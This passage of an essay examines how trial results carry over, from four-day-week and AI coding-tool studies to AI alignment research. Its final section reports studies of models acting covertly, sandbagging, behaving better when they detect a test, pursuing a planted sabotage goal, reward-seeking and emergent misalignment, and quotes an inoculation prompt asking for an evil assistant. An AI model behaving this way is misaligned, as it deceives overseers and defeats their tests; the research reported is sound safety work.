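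Average hours fell by 5.2 a week, or 13%, less than the 20% cut planned under the model. Only 82% of the firms offered a standard four-day week, and the others combined it with different arrangements or cut hours in another way. The study therefore measures the effects of a shorter week as firms adopted it in practice, and a strict four-day week could have larger or smaller effects.

Fan and colleagues did not measure output, revenue or quality of service in this study, and they did no medical tests. Employees rated their own ability to do their work higher after the change (7.83 out of 10, up from 7.04), but this is only their opinion of their productivity. Juliet Schor, one of the researchers, told Ed Cara of Gizmodo that the firms' performance data were incomplete (*New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*).

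Wen Fan, the lead author, points out that over 90% of the firms kept the new schedule, which suggests they were not worried about their profits. The decision to keep it is better evidence than a survey answer, because a firm bears the consequences if it decides wrongly. But Alex Soojung-Kim Pang, then a programme director at 4 Day Week Global, told The Irish Times that participating firms are biased towards making the shorter week work, and that too little is known about those that drop out. In his experience, a four-day week often ends because a new chief executive cancels it. If so, a firm's choice to keep the schedule partly reflects its current leader's commitment.

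### What a stake in the result can distort

Employees who want to keep their free day can give more favourable answers during a trial, which makes the measurement wrong. They can also work harder until the employer has decided, which produces a real gain that may not last.

| Outcome | Could employees colour the figures? | Could a temporary effort change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout, satisfaction and health in surveys | Yes | Yes, probably for the worse |
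| Productivity measures that teams choose and report | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue in the accounts | No | Yes |
| Sick days in personnel records | No | Yes, if people come to work ill |
| Survey answers at comparison firms | No | No |

Revenue figures avoid the problem of biased answers, but they depend on prices as well as on how much a firm sells. Veal notes that inflation was rising in 2022, when many of the trials took place, so a firm could have sold less and still reported higher revenue.

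If employees in the trial firms gave overly favourable answers, comparing them with employees at other firms does not correct for it. The comparison employees did not know that the survey had anything to do with a four-day week, so they had nothing to gain from sounding happy, and any exaggeration in the trial firms remains in the difference between the two groups.

When a reviewer raised this problem, Fan and colleagues replied that people had not given high marks to everything. Satisfaction with time rose by 2 points out of 10, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by 0.5 to 0.8. Haar made a similar check at Perpetual Guardian, where employees' ratings of their personality and the complexity of their jobs stayed the same. Both checks make it unlikely that employees rated everything higher out of general enthusiasm. But employees who want to keep a free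 day have a reason to give higher ratings to what it is supposed to improve, such as their satisfaction with time, and no reason to change how they rate their personality.

Fan and colleagues also argued that if employees exaggerate to keep the free day, they probably benefit from it. This is true, but we can't infer from it how large the benefit is, because a person can love having Fridays off and still be nearly as exhausted as before.

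Comparing employees within the trial firms is more informative, because they all stood to lose a free day. In an extra analysis for the reviewers, Fan and colleagues compared four groups of these employees with employees at the comparison firms.

| Change in weekly hours at trial firms | Burnout relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Fell by 8 or more | −0.72 |
| Fell by 5 to 7 | −0.65 |
| Fell by 1 to 4 | −0.55 |
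| Stayed the same or rose | −0.45 |

Employees whose hours did not fall still improved about 60% as much as those whose hours fell most, so most of the measured benefit did not depend on working less. It could have come from better-organised work, or from having a free day and working longer on the other four. It could also reflect exaggeration, or a difference between the firms that joined and those that did not.

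The remaining 40% did vary with hours. Exaggeration is less likely to explain this part, though an enthusiastic employee might report both fewer hours and less burnout. An unusually heavy workload could also keep a person's hours up and wear them out, so even this part may overstate the effect of working fewer hours.

Twelve months after the start, hours were still lower and well-being was still higher than before the trial, and only job satisfaction had slipped back a little. Employees have less reason to exaggerate once a firm has made the schedule permanent, so these results are useful evidence that much of the improvement was real. They are not conclusive, because the follow-up covers only firms that kept the schedule, and even a permanent policy can be revocable, as at Perpetual Guardian. An employer could remove most of the incentive to exaggerate by promising beforehand that survey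 answers would not affect whether it kept the schedule. But employees would still have a reason to work unusually hard during the trial if that decision depended on output.

### Would random assignment settle the dispute?

In 2025 a critic, Kauhanen, argued that trials of shorter hours need comparison groups, preferably randomised ones. Stronge, Burchell and Frayne (2025), in *Critics of shorter working week trials consistently miss the mark*, reply that several trials have had comparison groups, including those in Portugal and Germany. They consider randomised trials a poor fit for a change to a whole organisation, because another company would differ in its staff, finances and management, and splitting one company would cause resentment between those who got Fridays off and those who did not. Instead, they have usually compared an organisation before and after the change. Will Stronge runs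 the Autonomy Institute, which advises organisations on shorter hours, so he too has a stake in the debate.

The objection to splitting a company is reasonable, especially for small firms, but the objection to comparing companies is much weaker. Differences between firms tend to even out when many firms are assigned at random, as the schools in Kenya were. Comparing an organisation with its own past leaves the background trend in the result, as in England's catheter programme.

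A randomised trial of the four-day week also doesn't have to deny it to anyone permanently. If 100 firms signed up, the organisers could draw lots to decide which 50 start now and which 50 wait six months, then compare the two groups before the second one starts. The 141 organisations joined in six successive groups, so a staggered start is practical. The firms would have to accept a starting date chosen by lot, which Michigan's hospital units refused to do.

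But this trial would still include only volunteers, so it would better estimate the benefit in firms that want a four-day week but wouldn't show what would happen in firms that don't. One reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour asked the researchers to say that self-selection probably made their result an "upper bound" on the average effect. The researchers agreed that they had likely overestimated the effect, but noted that some firms joined mainly to solve hiring problems or while their managers were deeply divided.

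The trials probably overestimate the effect of a four-day week at other firms, but their results are not necessarily an upper bound. Firms that volunteer may already treat their staff well, which would leave less burnout to reduce. To calculate the site selection bias, as Allcott did for home energy reports, researchers would need results from firms that did not want to join.

Stronge and colleagues say they "do not claim universality" and that each pilot tests whether shorter hours suit that organisation. This is a reasonable defence if the reader is an employer planning a pilot. It does not help a government considering a law for all employers, and on that question the critics are right.

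The firms in these trials are also unlike much of the economy. Nearly half the employees in the 2025 study worked in professional services, and 73% had a college education. Veal found only three manufacturers in the large British trial, and doubts that manufacturers could become another 20% more efficient after a century of looking for savings. Schor expects the four-day week to be difficult for firms that have already streamlined their work without exhausting their staff, and for manufacturers that face strong foreign competition.

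In restaurants and health care, Fan and colleagues expect employers to benefit mainly because fewer people resign. Part of that benefit may shrink if the whole industry adopts a four-day week. A nurse has less reason to stay at a hospital for its four-day week if every other hospital in town has one too.

### When the law cuts hours

Studies of laws that shorten the working week provide evidence from reluctant employers. France reduced its standard week from 39 hours to 35, and Portugal and South Korea have also cut theirs. Delaney and Casey's review cites two studies of these reforms. Lepinteur (2019) found that people in France and Portugal became more satisfied with their jobs and their free time, and Ahn (2016) found that people in South Korea exercised more and were less likely to smoke.

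These results partly support the trials. Employees could not lose their shorter hours by complaining in a survey, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefits. The reforms also covered firms whose managers would not have volunteered for a trial.

Other research that Delaney and Casey review is less favourable. Where employers cut hours without reducing workloads or adding staff, some employees reported more intense and stressful work. In France, lower-skilled workers, especially women, were more likely to say their conditions had got worse, because their hours had become less predictable. Economists still disagree about whether the 35-hour week raised labour costs and made French firms less competitive. Average satisfaction could therefore rise even if some workers were worse off, and the rise would not show whether employers could afford the change.

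The legal reforms also differed from the trials in what they required. France's law cut hours by about 10% on paper, fairly close to the 13% that the trial firms achieved, but it did not guarantee a free day. It also could not make managers spend eight weeks looking for unnecessary meetings. The results for employees whose hours did not fall might suggest that the benefit comes mainly from reorganising work. If so, a law that changes only the hours could miss much of that benefit.

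Fan and colleagues suggest that governments sponsor a randomised trial, according to Springer Nature's *Four-day workweek improves worker well-being*. Sponsorship alone would not bring in reluctant employers, because a government-funded trial could still use only volunteers. But a government could require randomly chosen offices of its own to shorten their week, even if their managers objected. It could then compare the offices whose managers favoured the idea with those whose managers opposed it, using records of completed work as well as surveys.

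## AI coding tools: one eager firm and a hundred thousand developers

The trials of the four-day week had little reliable data on output, but software companies have plenty because the systems that store their code record every change. Developers submit finished work as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that colleagues review before merging them into the product. Companies often count pull requests to judge whether AI coding tools are worth the money, although more merged changes do not necessarily mean more or better software.

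### A target of twice as many changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. Its monthly bill for one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per active developer in nine months.

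The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. This is a before-and-after comparison, like the Michigan catheter study, so the increase includes any background trend. Comparing AI users with non-users would be no better, because the early users were far more productive even before they had the tools.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting the tools, while those co-workers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 30% and the co-workers' by 10%, so the estimated effect is 1.30 / 1.10, or a gain of about 18%.

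By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. The researchers' main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise that the method does not attribute to AI. AI may have caused some of that rise too, since 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

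The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with developers who had not yet started, estimate average gains of 14% and 18% after adoption, but neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But some developers may have started using AI in the same month they began working harder, and none of the methods would detect that.

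Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. They apparently didn't, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But AI tools tend to write longer code, so larger pull requests are weak evidence of more useful work.

### Less human review

Code review changed a great deal, although the company's target did not cover it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. As human review declined, the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

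Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but reveals little about undiscovered faults or code that will be hard to maintain. An executive who looked only at the target would have seen a success and had no reason to ask about either.

Reviewers at other companies have also come under pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting the next few lines of code, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. All 718 firms appear in the records of one company that analyses engineering work, so they probably monitor their developers' output more closely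 than most firms do.

### Would other firms gain less?

He and colleagues call their company "an unusually favorable site for an AI rollout" and consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company was keen on AI, had unlimited budgets for the tools and was writing a lot of new code.

The data support the last of these reasons. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance. If both figures held elsewhere, a firm that did three quarters of its work in new repositories would gain about 36%, and a firm with the opposite mix about 20%. Nobody can make the same calculation for budgets, training or management's enthusiasm, because these were the same for all the developers.

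Firms that adopt later could still gain more, because they will start with better tools. How much better tools help depends on why the gain grew over time. If it grew because developers needed practice, a new firm would have to wait for most of the benefit, but if it grew because the AI models improved, the firm could get much of the benefit at once. He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because developers' use of AI rose steeply in the same months that better models came out.

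Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found evidence that better models increase the gain from AI coding tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. For those who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain levelled off, then rose sharply after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. Early users of an older tool, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no such growth.

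The same study gives another reason not to take "upper bound" literally. Developers in the study submitted about 150% more pull requests once they had adopted every kind of tool, compared with 46% more at the eager company. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers gained most. Full-time engineers at a company probably resemble the most active developers, whose gains were much smaller.

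### From more code to more software

Demirer and colleagues matched each new user of a tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They measured output at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, which are versions of a program packaged for other people to use. A commit is a small saved change, and a pull request usually contains several.

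| Gain after 21 to 30 weeks | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task alone. Each column shows what that kind of tool adds, so a developer who used all three would make about 180% more commits.

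News reports give different figures for the rise in releases. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives 20%, while Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* gives 30%. Both figures come from the paper. The 20% is for interactive agents alone, and the 30% adds the 10% from autocomplete. The 30% is therefore the better figure to compare with the 180% rise in commits, though this comparison still slightly overstates the gap, because the commit figure includes the work of autonomous agents and the release figure does not. The release estimates also cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

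Some of the measured gain may reflect timing, since people tend to try a new tool just before a busy period. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI features. They found no lasting effect on commits for one and a 23% increase for the other. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the measured effect of AI tools on commits, but not most of it.

Developers released more apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. Monthly releases on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the new apps together attracted no more ratings in their first three months than earlier new apps had. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps did not rise in Google's Play Store or the Chrome Web Store either.

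The extra apps may be poor. People also have limited time for apps, so when every developer publishes more, the apps compete for the same users. A trial inside one firm would miss this industry-wide effect. But app store figures don't cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, as He and colleagues' company does.

### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by bottlenecks. Someone has to check new code, fit it into the product and decide when to publish it, and faster coding does not speed up that work. They describe each stage with a formula. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, then output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

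(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on output from the previous stage, and the 0.25 is the weight on human work. The exponent of −3 means extra code is a poor substitute for that work. The researchers chose these values to fit the results for autocomplete, which multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives a factor of 1.54 for the number of files changed. Repeating it for each later stage gives 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured gain in releases of 10%.

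Even if A is infinitely large, so that the first term in the formula disappears, releases rise by only about 9.5%. According to this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing could provide. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that people do not shift their effort to the stages that need it. Interactive agents also raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they help with those stages directly. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve.

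The result of a company's trial can depend on which outcome it measures. With interactive agents, 65% more pull requests came with 20% more releases. If the eager company's pull requests led to releases at the same rate, its 46% gain in pull requests would mean about 14% more releases. This is a rough guess, since companies plan releases differently from volunteers on GitHub, but it shows that the company's target, pull requests, could grow much more than what its customers receive.

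*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of many studies, also finds smaller effects where researchers measure more of the work. The highest estimates come from developers themselves and from companies that sell the tools, and the lowest come from independent measurements. The extremes are about 70 percentage points apart.

### The same tool at different companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer had run the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot. Each company first gave access to randomly chosen developers or teams. Accenture abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants.

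| Trial | Change in pull requests among users | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | 43 |
| Accenture, abandoned | −39% | 37 |

The estimates range from a large loss to a large gain, but this does not show that Copilot's effect differed between companies. If the effect were the same in all four trials, chance would spread the estimates at least this widely about three times in ten. The estimates are also consistent with large differences in the true effects. The three completed trials included nearly 5,000 developers, enough to estimate an average gain of 26% (standard error 10), but three such imprecise results provide almost no information about how much the true effect varies between companies (tau).

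The choice of outcome made a clearer difference than the choice of trial. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, the gain was 180% when measured in commits but 30% when measured in releases. Estimates from the completed trials differ by a factor of three at most, and much of that difference may be due to chance. A manager judging whether a result applies to another firm should therefore check what the trial counted as well as where it took place.

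The figures in the table are for developers who used Copilot, and between 30% and 40% of those with access never tried it. If non-users gain nothing, a company that gives everyone access should expect a gain of roughly 16% to 18%, not 26%. Take-up depended on what the company did. At Microsoft, which only sent an email, 8.5% of the chosen developers signed up in the first two weeks. At Accenture, which provided training and asked managers to encourage use, about 60% had adopted it within two months. A reluctant firm might therefore gain much less from the same licences.

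These trials also allow a check on He and colleagues' method. Cui and colleagues ignored the random assignment and compared users with their own past output, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. They found gains of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer, compared with randomised estimates of 27%, 18% and 54%. The randomised estimates are imprecise, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the errors could go in either direction, which is a reason to treat the eager company's 46% with caution. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists other studies without random assignment, including some in which researchers had to guess who was using AI. Their results range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests.

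### Developers who would not work without AI

Microsoft ended its trial in May 2023 because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI tools and wanted them too. By late 2025 such demand had become a serious problem for researchers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

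In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

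According to METR (2026), these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few such tasks can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 4% on nine of them and by 80% on the tenth. The average saving is then 11.6%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show a saving of 4%, however carefully METR randomises the other nine.

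This resembles site selection bias, but it involves people and tasks rather than sites, and the keenest users lower the estimate by staying away. The trial can still be fair for the tasks that developers submit. However, some developers failed to finish tasks on which METR had not allowed AI, and one finished none of them, which makes the comparison itself unequal. If people mostly abandon the hardest tasks, the remaining work without AI looks quicker than it should, which also hides some of AI's benefit.

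METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers whatever they thought of AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those keenest on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part.

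How much this bias matters depends on which developers' gains the reader wants to predict. METR's second trial is poor at predicting what enthusiastic developers gain from AI, because many of them did not take part. It may better predict the gains at a company that plans to make AI compulsory for developers who have been content to work without it, since the participants were more like those developers.

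## Training models to behave well: results that shrank outside the first test

The coding trials measured how people work with AI models. AI labs also run trials on the models themselves, to find out whether a new kind of training makes them behave better. Unlike some of METR's developers, a model cannot refuse to take part, but it can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

Before another lab can rely on a result of this kind, the good behaviour seen in tests has to carry over to real use. The method also has to work on other models and in that lab's own training process, which uses different data and stages.

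Most labs train models in roughly the same order. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some labs add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on example conversations and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. When a lab tests a new training method, its training process is the trial site, like a hospital or a utility, and the rest of its training is that site's usual practice.

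### Written rules against covert behaviour

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a trial the company ran with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

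They wrote a short set of rules. The model must not act covertly or deceive anyone strategically, must resist any instruction or pressure to do so, and must report violations. If it is unsure whether something breaks the rules, it should assume so. If it cannot comply, it should refuse and tell a human. Under further principles, it should share its reasoning and should not excuse deception as serving a greater good.

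OpenAI then trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read these rules and reason about them before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The training covered a narrow set of situations in which the model had a reason to break a rule secretly. The 26 tests, built by different researchers, were much broader. They included over 180 situations, ranging from software projects to office work and games, and tested for sabotage and deliberate underperformance as well as secret rule-breaking.

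Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a cut of about 97% in both. This is good evidence that the training improved behaviour in situations it hadn't included, and that it worked on a second model from the same lab. A few serious failures remained, including some in which the model reasoned about the rules and then broke them anyway.

OpenAI also tested the training on conversations representative of real use, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. The deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a cut of 55%. A 97% cut would have brought it to about 1%.

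OpenAI says the two results are not directly comparable because it measured deception in the conversations with a different method. The conversations also did not include the elaborate scheming scenarios of the 26 tests. The gap between 97% and 55% therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit disappears in real use. The 31.4% is also not the rate of deception in ordinary conversations, because the set included prompts that might lead a model to deceive. Still, someone who had seen only the 26 tests would have expected a much larger improvement in these conversations, and the company does not fully understand why it was smaller.

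A lab could measure the effect in real use more directly by giving the newly trained model to a random half of its users and the existing model to the rest, then checking samples of conversations from both groups.

### When the model recognises the test

One possible reason for the smaller improvement is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. o3 and o4-mini write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for signs of this awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to grade a record of its own deliberate underperformance and was told that an honest grade would stop its release. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it worked out that it was being tested.

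| Training | Samples that mention being tested, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-scheming training, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Anti-scheming training, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Experimental reinforcement learning for capabilities, no safety training | 2.0% | 20.6% |

The rise in o3's awareness of being tested could have coincided with the fall in covert actions by chance, so the researchers edited the model's reasoning. It acted covertly more often when they removed its thoughts about being tested and let it continue, and less often when they added such thoughts. Awareness of being tested therefore changes o3's behaviour, and some of the improvement seen in the tests may not appear where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

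The table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement test awareness could explain. If o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples in which it mentioned a test after training, awareness would account for 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. On these figures, most of o3's improvement must have another cause, but awareness could explain most of o4-mini's. These limits count only awareness that the model puts into words, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

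The bottom row of the table may matter more for later models. The training in that row had nothing to do with safety, yet awareness rose tenfold. If other labs' training has the same effect, the same tests will reveal less about each new generation of models.

Apollo Research also reports that when OpenAI continued to train o4-mini on other skills, such as coding, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still less than a tenth of the original 8.7%. The model also began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. A lab that does safety training partway through its process should expect some weakening of this kind, and other processes could weaken the effect faster.

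In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal, but further probing found cases where the model still pursued it. The researchers did not try to make the model resist the training, as a more capable schemer might.

The study predates GPT-5, and OpenAI put updated results for that model in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. A lower rate in a later model is weak evidence for this method, because many other things change between models. Infection rates similarly fell in English hospitals that had not yet joined Matching Michigan. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that the kind of reinforcement learning labs use in production increases reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model believes its grader will reward. Visible misbehaviour could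 therefore fall from one model to the next even if the models were only getting better at satisfying graders.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

The anti-scheming training came late in the process, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, including stories of machines that deceive people or seize power. A model might learn from these stories how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

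To test this, the researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents took the form of news articles, research papers, film plots and so on. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

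The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. For 2,671 questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, with an average of more than 2,800 per question showing an AI behaving well. They generated none for the other 1,503. The figures below are the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

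| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good documents persisted after the team's post-training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

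A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining*, a LessWrong post about the study, suspected that much of the effect came from how closely the test questions resembled the training documents. The gain was about as large on questions without matching documents (right-hand column), which partly answers this concern. But one AI model wrote all the questions, in the same two-choice format and about the same kinds of danger, so even the questions without matching documents were fairly close to what the models had read.

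### OpenAI's attempt to carry the result over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) tested the documents in a training process much closer to a commercial one. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and skipped this stage for the third. All three then went through the same post-training in mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask or strengthen the documents' effect.

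On the original questions, the three models came out in the expected order. The model with good documents did best and the one with bad documents did worst, but all three scored much higher than in the first study and the differences between them were smaller.

The chat tests covered seven kinds of behaviour, including deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and blackmail. On five of the seven, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did about the same. The first did better on blackmail, but the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

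In the agent tests, the models carried out tasks in which they could cheat or break rules secretly. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly. The model with good documents was the best of the three at not falsifying logs and the worst at checking long documents.

Korbak and colleagues kept the documents the same, so in that respect fidelity was high, but much else changed.

| | Tice and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues |
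|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 340 million tokens |
| When the model read it | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining |
| Other text mixed in | About 99% of the total | None |
| Post-training | Example conversations and ranked answers, some about safety | Example answers, then reinforcement learning in maths, coding and reasoning |
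| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, chat tests and agent tests |

So much changed at once that the comparison cannot show which change mattered, but some explanations are unlikely. Timing is probably not the main one, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added 500 million tokens at the very end of pretraining. It is also unlikely that OpenAI's models were already too well behaved to improve, at least in conversation, because their scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning.

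The effect must have shrunk partly because the agent tasks resembled the documents less than the questions did. The same three OpenAI models differed on the questions but not on the agent tasks, and a change of lab or post-training cannot by itself explain a difference between two tests of the same models. Reinforcement learning probably also contributed. Korbak and colleagues found that the harm from the bad documents tended to disappear during this stage, which the original study did not include.

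OpenAI's result therefore limits the original finding without refuting it. Training a model on documents about AI behaviour changes how it answers questions that resemble those documents, and this held in a second lab. But the result did not support the further hope that such documents would make a commercial AI agent behave better. Tice and colleagues had not claimed to show this. They listed the lack of agent tests and reinforcement learning as limitations, and their models were too weak for agent tasks. Korbak and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and think other kinds of documents might work better.

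Both studies trained each version only once. Asking a model thousands of questions measures that model precisely, but it cannot show how much the result would change if the lab repeated the training. In the same way, adding teams at one insurer cannot show how insurers differ. Some of the odder results, such as the bad documents producing better behaviour than the good ones on one test, could be due to chance.

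### How little later training it takes

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily later training can undo the effect of documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by picking the cheapest crew. The charter's rules share work out fairly and never mention cost. The researchers trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew.

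When the researchers later gave the model cases where the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples hadn't shown which should take priority, but the documents had led the model to favour the charter. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the clerk broke the charter to choose the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

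In conversation, the two models still described and endorsed the charter about equally. A lab that checked its training by asking the model about its values would have missed the change. The post-training method also mattered. In a different model, the documents' effect on behaviour was 34% after fine-tuning on examples but 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task.

These results suggest one way a method could fail at a second lab. Even if the lab copies the documents exactly, they may have little effect if a small part of its other data rewards a different motive. The setting is artificial, though, and the researchers ran most versions only once. They also expect leading labs to have better methods than the public ones they used.

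### Asking for bad behaviour during training

A lab cannot always remove bad examples from its training data, and these can worsen a model's behaviour in a surprisingly wide range of areas. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, models that had learned to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage by asking for the bad behaviour during training. The lab adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad example, then leaves it out after training. The model's general character is then less likely to change, because the instruction already explains the bad answers. Two groups published the method in October 2025, both in papers called *Inoculation Prompting*: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and Wichers and colleagues.

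Wichers and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a harmless example. Their training encouraged answers that were both playful and short, but they wanted only the playfulness. When they asked for short answers during training and dropped the request afterwards, the model was almost as playful as it would have been without the request, and its answers showed almost none of the brevity.

Tan and colleagues already knew that the unwanted behaviour was still in the model. Their inoculated models behaved well by default, but an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. This is not very surprising, since the instruction asks for it. More worryingly, "You write secure code" also brought some of the bad behaviour back.

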